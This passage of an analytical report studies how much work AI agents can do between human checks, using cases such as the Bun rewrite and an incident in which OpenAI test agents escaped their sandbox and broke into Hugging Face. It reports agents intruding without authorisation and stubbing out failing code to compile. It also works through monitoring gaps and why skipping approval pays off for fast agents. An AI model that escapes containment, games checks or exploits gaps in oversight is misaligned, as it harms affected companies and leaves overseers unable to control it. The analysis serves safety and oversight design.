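At *s* = 5 and with no waits, one agent could do 180 to 240 human hours of work in that time. The only comparison with people is ter Haar's remark that two-week planning cycles now take two days with agents working nonstop. That is seven times faster on the calendar. But a person works about 80 hours in two weeks, and agents running nonstop work 48 hours in two days. The overall speedup would be only 1.7 if the cycle contained one person's work, and 8.3 if it contained the work of a team of five. The article doesn't give the size of the team.

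NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that successful intrusions in the criminal campaign typically took agents around 23 hours. The article carries Reuters' account of findings by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. The figure excludes failed attempts, and the article doesn't separate working time from waiting or estimate how long a person would have needed. More than 100 intrusions of that length would take over three months one after another, but the campaign had been going for only a few weeks, so many of them must have overlapped.

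Anthropic's longest widely reported run produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean so that software can check it down to the basic axioms (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). Dozens of Claude agents worked largely by themselves for about 11 days, according to *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Direct Message News, 2026).

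Together the agents wrote 13 million lines, which Lean checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, confirmed that the result was correct. People gave only occasional high-level guidance, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The 11 days exclude earlier attempts, which had already supplied about 7% of the proof's substantive lines.

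The project used about 6 billion output tokens, according to *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026). The figures given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 68 tokens a second at standard speed and 170 in fast mode. At those speeds, one agent would need 1.1 to 2.8 years to write that much. Finishing in 11 days would take 37 to 93 agents writing nonstop, which fits the report of "dozens" of agents.

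This run is good evidence that agents can produce a very large result that a computer can check, but we can't calculate a speed ratio from it. Mathematicians had expected the project to take several more years, but those are calendar years, and nobody has stated how many hours they would have worked. The proof's length doesn't help us estimate those hours, because it is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, and people might have written a much shorter proof.

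### Eleven days of rewriting Bun

The best documented long run is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents converted the 535,496 lines of Zig. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He therefore has an interest in making the result look good, but he also published detailed logs and a list of what went wrong.

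He first discussed the translation rules with Claude for about three hours and tested them on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026. In a typical workflow, one Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 Claudes each, or 64 in total.

The agents wrote the code in about two days and fixed the compiler errors in about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. (The article puts the number of errors at about 1,600, but Sumner's figure is 16,000.) Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's automated test system, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a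 half later, but the final build, which passed on all six platforms, came on 14 May.

The agents were active in most hours, but their activity varied widely. Sumner's log has at least one commit in 208 of the 234 hours from the first commit to the last. The agents made about 3,800 commits on 6 May, nearly 60% of the total, but only 55 on 10 May. Commits are an imperfect measure of work, since an agent may spend hours on a single change, but "64 Claudes for 11 days" clearly overstates the activity on most days.

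The run was also heavily supervised. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes after he first set the agents to work on all the files, they began to disrupt each other's work by running commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes. Later, some agents got code to compile by replacing the failing functions with empty placeholders. They stopped within a few hours of Sumner changing one instruction. Either problem could have wasted a night of work if it had started just after he went to bed.

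The Rust version passed more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives counts. The agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and the existing tests worked for both versions because they were written in a third language. People later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and all have been fixed. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports that claim.

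| Run | Agents | Idle time | Human input | Result | Check | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App business, 24 hours | One | Not given | An opening instruction | Five new users, no new revenue | Bottleneck Labs | Not given |
| Seven businesses, 72 hours | One each | Most of the run, for almost all | An opening instruction | No revenue | Bottleneck Labs | Not given |
| Monks' software, 36–48 hours | Several on longer projects | Not given | Written requirements | Not described | The agents | Not given |
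| Intrusions, about 23 hours each | Number not given | Not given | Brief instructions | Successful intrusions | Fagerland, partly Reuters | Not given |
| Fermat proof, 11 days | Dozens | Not given | Occasional guidance | 13 million lines | Lean and Buzzard | Several calendar years, no hours |
| Bun, 11 days | Up to 64 | Not given, but activity very uneven | Close monitoring | Working program | Existing tests, then users | Three engineers for a year |

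### What the formula would have predicted for Bun

Bun is the only run in the table with an estimate of human time that can go into the formula. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 working hours each, that is 6,000 hours. One agent at *s* = 5 would need 1,200 hours, or 50 days, without waits. Since many agents shared the port, the fair comparison is with a range of assumptions about how well the work divides:

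| Assumption at s = 5, no waits | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 50 days |
| 16 groups of four Claudes, each as fast as one agent | 3.1 days |
| 64 agents share the work perfectly | 19 hours |
| What happened | 11 days |

The port used up to 64 agents but was only about 4.5 times as fast as the estimate for one agent. Much of the difference comes from how Sumner organised the work, with three of every four Claudes checking or correcting. The rest presumably comes from waiting for tests, problems with the shared machine (which crashed several times) and stages with less work to share.

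The token count gives a separate check on *s*. The port used 690 million output tokens. If Fable wrote at 68 to 170 tokens a second, as Opus 4.6 did, the writing took 1,130 to 2,820 hours, equivalent to 4 to 11 instances of Claude writing nonstop for the 11 days. Dividing 6,000 human hours by that writing time gives a ratio of 2.1 to 5.3. The starting value of 5 is near the top of that range, which makes sense because the token count includes reviews, corrections and failed attempts. The calculation leaves out the time spent running commands, and Fable's actual speed is unknown.

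The estimate of 6,000 hours is the weakest part of this comparison, because nobody did the port by hand. If the true figure were half as large, the ratio would be between 1.1 and 2.7, and if it were twice as large, the ratio would be between 4.3 and 10.6. The estimate also assumes engineers who already knew the code. Newcomers like METR's contractors would take longer, so the ratio would be higher if they were the comparison.

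The port also does not show that Claude Fable 5 has a horizon of 6,000 hours. The work averages about four human hours for each of the 1,448 files, and the agents always had the original code to follow. Some of the work depended on decisions that affected many files, such as how to divide the program into about 100 parts. But most of the project resembled METR's thousand separate mathematics problems more than one very long task.

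For a similar project, it would be better to estimate each stage separately than to divide the total by the number of agents. Writing the code and getting it to compile took about 2.5 of the 11 days. With twice as many agents, those stages might have taken half as long, but the port would still have taken nearly ten days unless testing had sped up too.

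## How much an agent can do between two human checks

An agent left running from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday is unsupervised for 64 hours. Solving the formula for human time shows that, at *s* = 5 with no waits, this is enough time for 64 × 5 = 320 human hours of work, or eight working weeks. If a quarter of the human time is waiting, it is enough for 64/0.4 = 160 human hours.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon is unlikely to finish 320 hours, or eight weeks, of connected work by Monday, because that is 20 times its horizon. If the work were one connected task, Ord's model would put the chance of success at 2^(−20), about one in a million. METR's curve, with the slope used earlier, gives about 7%. Both figures are extrapolations.

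The agent could do much better on shorter tasks. The table uses METR's curve and assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

| Human time per task | Tasks that fit into the weekend | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 320 | 91% | 292 |
| 3.1 hours | 103 | 80% | 83 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 320 hours | 1 | 7% | 0.07 |

Ten failures in 20 attempts seriously limit an agent's usefulness for work. But if an agent tries to do something harmful without permission, a single success may be enough to cause the harm.

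### Choosing the interval between checks

The room for work, in human hours, depends on the agent's speed, the waits and how often someone looks:

| Time between checks | s = 2, no waits | s = 5, no waits | s = 50, no waits | s = 5, w = 0.25 | s = 50, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| One night (16 hours) | 32 | 80 | 800 | 40 | 60 |
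| One weekend (64 hours) | 128 | 320 | 3,200 | 160 | 242 |

An agent ten times as fast does ten times as much if it never has to wait, but only about 50% more if the waiting share is 0.25. At that share, no agent, however fast, could do more than 256 hours' worth of work in a weekend. Checking twice as often halves the figure in every column, so it helps even if the estimates of *s* and *w* are wrong.

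To keep the work between checks below eight human hours, someone would have to check an agent at *s* = 5 every 96 minutes if it has no waits, and every 3.2 hours if *w* is 0.25. At *s* = 50, the intervals are about 10 minutes and 2.1 hours. The longer intervals are risky because an agent that leaves its assigned task may no longer have those waits. Without them, the agent at *s* = 50 could do about 106 human hours of work in 2.1 hours. It is therefore safer to assume that *w* is zero.

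A check also has to catch the problem. Suppose something goes wrong at a random moment and each check notices it with an independent probability *q*. The next check is half an interval away on average, and each miss adds a whole interval, so the average delay is:

interval · (1/q − 1/2)

Hourly checks that each have a one-in-five chance of catching a problem take 4.5 hours on average to catch it. In that time, an agent at *s* = 5 can do work that would take a human 22.5 hours. Daily checks that always catch the problem take 12 hours on average.

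### How long the Hugging Face intrusion went unnoticed

Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals and its operators can no longer stop it. Whether they can stop it depends partly on how soon they notice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how long it can take operators to notice, though it was not a loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing.

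OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also puts the start of the attack on the 11th, and reports that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

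| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The agents reach the outside internet | OpenAI |
| Saturday 11 | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | OpenAI, METR |
| Monday 13, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face reconstructed | Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| Friday 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | OpenAI |
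| Sunday 19, 12:03 | An alert reaches OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Sunday 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | OpenAI |
| Monday 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI makes the connection public | OpenAI |

Press accounts differ slightly on the timing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, probably because Hugging Face's reconstruction of the agents' actions begins then. According to Reuters' sources, as reported by Hindustan Times, OpenAI employees found evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first discussed the incident around the 20th. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but didn't name them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports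 a gap of about ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, close to the 64 hours of an unattended weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's delay was longer, with more than eight days between the start of the intrusion and the alert. At *s* = 5 and with no waits, one agent could do about 1,000 human hours of work in that time. The agents didn't use the time that way, since many of their runs had ended by 13 July. The intrusion also isn't a test of the formula for a single agent, because about 700 agents took part.

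People had looked earlier without seeing the whole problem. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to unexpected activity in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline and fixed the faults it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the outside internet again early the next day. In the formula for delay, *q* was low. More frequent checks of the same quality might have helped less than a single check in which staff recognised the problem.

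Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Its timeline lists at least six further unauthorised steps by agents in that period. The delay may be partly because the alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

### How much faster detection has become

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company replayed the July activity with the new system in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. (The replay apparently counts from an escape on the night of 9 July, because OpenAI's report puts the first outside access three days before the intrusion.)

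OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so that result benefits from hindsight. A real case in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has also shortened the time it needs to stop a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

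| Delay | Length | Human hours at s = 5 | Human hours at s = 50 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the instruction to stop until the output ends | 35 s | 0.05 | 0.5 | 日本時事新聞 |
| From the breach to a person's review, September | up to 18 min | 1.5 | 15 | Business Today |
| From the escape to the alert, in the replay | about 30 min | 2.5 | 25 | Business Today |
| From the alert to the first attempts to stop the runs, 19 July | 5 h 34 min | 28 | 278 | OpenAI |
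| From the start of the intrusion to the alert, July | 8.3 days | 1,000 | 10,000 | OpenAI |

The delay fell from 8.3 days to 18 minutes, a factor of more than 600, which is far more than any plausible increase in an agent's speed over the same few months. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the September figure covers one incident that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, and leaves out any breach that the monitoring missed. The monitoring also requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

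### Whether speed works against the people watching

A faster agent gets more done in any fixed delay, but it also leaves more traces, which can partly cancel the advantage. Suppose one unauthorised action in 1,000 sets off an alarm. The agent then takes 1,000 such actions on average before the alarm, however fast it works, so doubling its speed halves the average time to the alarm.

People's responses do not speed up in the same way. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 163 an hour across all the agents. At that rate, the agents would take about 50 actions in 18 minutes and about 900 in five and a half hours. Agents twice as fast would take twice as many. Automated detection can keep pace with faster agents, but the faster the agents are, the more they can do while people wake up, understand an alert and decide what to do.

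AI can shorten some of the human work too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it would normally expect to take days. But the investigators were delayed because the commercial models they tried first blocked the material, which looked like an attack, and they had to switch to a model they could run themselves. Setting up such a model in advance would avoid that delay.

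How agents use the time between checks also matters. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they gave to the company's cloud service. Agents trying to cause damage would have had the same amount of time to do it.

### Whether waits give people time to step in

External waits can protect people because they also slow down an agent that is doing something it shouldn't, which gives someone more time to notice. A wait helps only if it lasts longer than people need to detect the problem and respond. A 20-hour incubation is long enough if they need 18 minutes, but not if they need eight days.

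The July timeline supports this, since the extra time was useful only once something could detect the escape. About 76 hours passed between the agents' first outside access and the start of the intrusion. The agents were working during that time, but OpenAI had the same opportunity to detect the escape that a three-day wait would have given it, and missed it. In the replay, the new monitoring gave more than 30 hours' warning before the same intrusion.

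Many digital actions leave much less time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from their first foothold to wide control of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. They didn't have to wait for a delivery, a committee's decision or a chemical reaction. Those 13 hours would fit between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. on an ordinary weeknight.

Some digital work does involve long waits. An agent training a more capable successor would need thousands of chips for weeks or months, going by DeepSeek-V3's training run, which took nearly two months. Such a run would be hard to hide from whoever owns the chips. Waits therefore protect better against an AI that has to build something large than against one that only has to copy, delete or publish something that already exists.

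Some waits also depended on the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, so a run blocked on a Friday evening would sit idle until Monday. OpenAI reports that its newer long-running model often kept trying. An operator who relied on the agent to stop and ask would lose that protection just by switching models.

### What an agent gains by skipping approval

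An agent acting without permission doesn't have to wait for approval, but it lacks the access that approval would give it. An intruder may need days to get into a system that an employee with a password can log in to within seconds. Most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed failed.

Suppose a job takes two human hours once someone has approved it, and the approval takes 64 hours. An agent at *s* = 5 finishes in 64.4 hours. Without approval, getting in takes another 150 human hours of work. The agent's speed then decides which route is quicker:

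| Speed ratio | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 h | 152 h |
| 5 | 64.4 h | 30.4 h |
| 50 | 64.0 h | 3.0 h |

Skipping the approval saves time whenever the extra work it requires, measured in human hours, is less than *s* times the wait. A fast agent therefore has a lot to gain from breaking the rules here, and a slow one has little. Faster approvals would remove much of this difference. If someone answered within an hour, the agent at *s* = 5 would finish in 1.4 hours with permission and take more than 20 times as long by breaking in.

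The calculation leaves out the chance of failure. At a 16-hour horizon, 150 hours of connected work is more than nine half-lives, so Ord's model gives a success rate of about 0.2%. But the agent may be able to retry parts of a break-in separately, and hundreds of agents can try different routes at once. Lack of access is a stronger barrier when each failed attempt risks an alarm.

This is a reason to use controls that act before a step rather than after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes "blocking safeguards" alongside monitoring. If a system reliably blocks an action until someone approves it, the agent can't finish before that person responds, however fast it works. But the block has to cover every way the agent could take the action. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

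### Human time and elapsed time in risk thresholds

Companies that develop advanced AI set thresholds at which they will add safeguards or stop. The amount of work an agent can do unsupervised depends on both its horizon and its speed, so a threshold based on only one of them can miss a large change in risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that AI able to improve itself could create "new challenges for human control". A critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes the framework's definition of its highest level, Critical. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the elapsed time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months.

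The one-fifth criterion measures the speed of the whole development process, including waits. By Amdahl's law, no agent could make that process five times as fast if more than a fifth of the original time was waiting that nobody can shorten. Agents might therefore do unsupervised digital work over a weekend that would take humans thousands of hours, while slow training runs kept the company below the threshold. The criterion is also hard to apply early, because several months of faster progress are hard to confirm before they have happened.

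According to the critique, the framework defines neither a generational improvement nor how many months count as several. The critique proposes stopping when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. That threshold would be clearer, but METR measures horizons in human time and counts two months as about 334 working hours. An agent at human speed would need two weeks of nonstop work for a task that long, an agent at *s* = 5 would need 67 hours, and one at *s* = 50 would need less than seven. All three would cross the threshold at the same horizon, but people would have much less time to notice a problem with the faster agents.

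According to its page of current horizons, METR chooses which models to evaluate partly by whether the results will help assess the risks of autonomy. Even so, the published horizons don't account for how fast the agents work.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also includes long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning an area that might pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. The category still affected a decision about safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out required protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy. Fortune explains the term as the ability to operate independently over extended periods. That could mean completing a task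 that would take a human many hours or running for many hours, and a fast agent could complete such a task in a much shorter run.

OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so these definitions may change. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models.

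If a provider runs the same weights on faster chips, the perplexity stays the same, but the agent can do more between two human checks. The monitoring requirement could account for this if developers had to pass it at the highest speed they offer.

One way to do so would be to limit the human hours of work an agent can do before people can detect a problem and stop the agent. With a limit of 16 human hours and no waits, a total response time of 30 minutes would be short enough for any agent up to *s* = 32. The five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs on 19 July would be too long even for an agent at *s* = 3.
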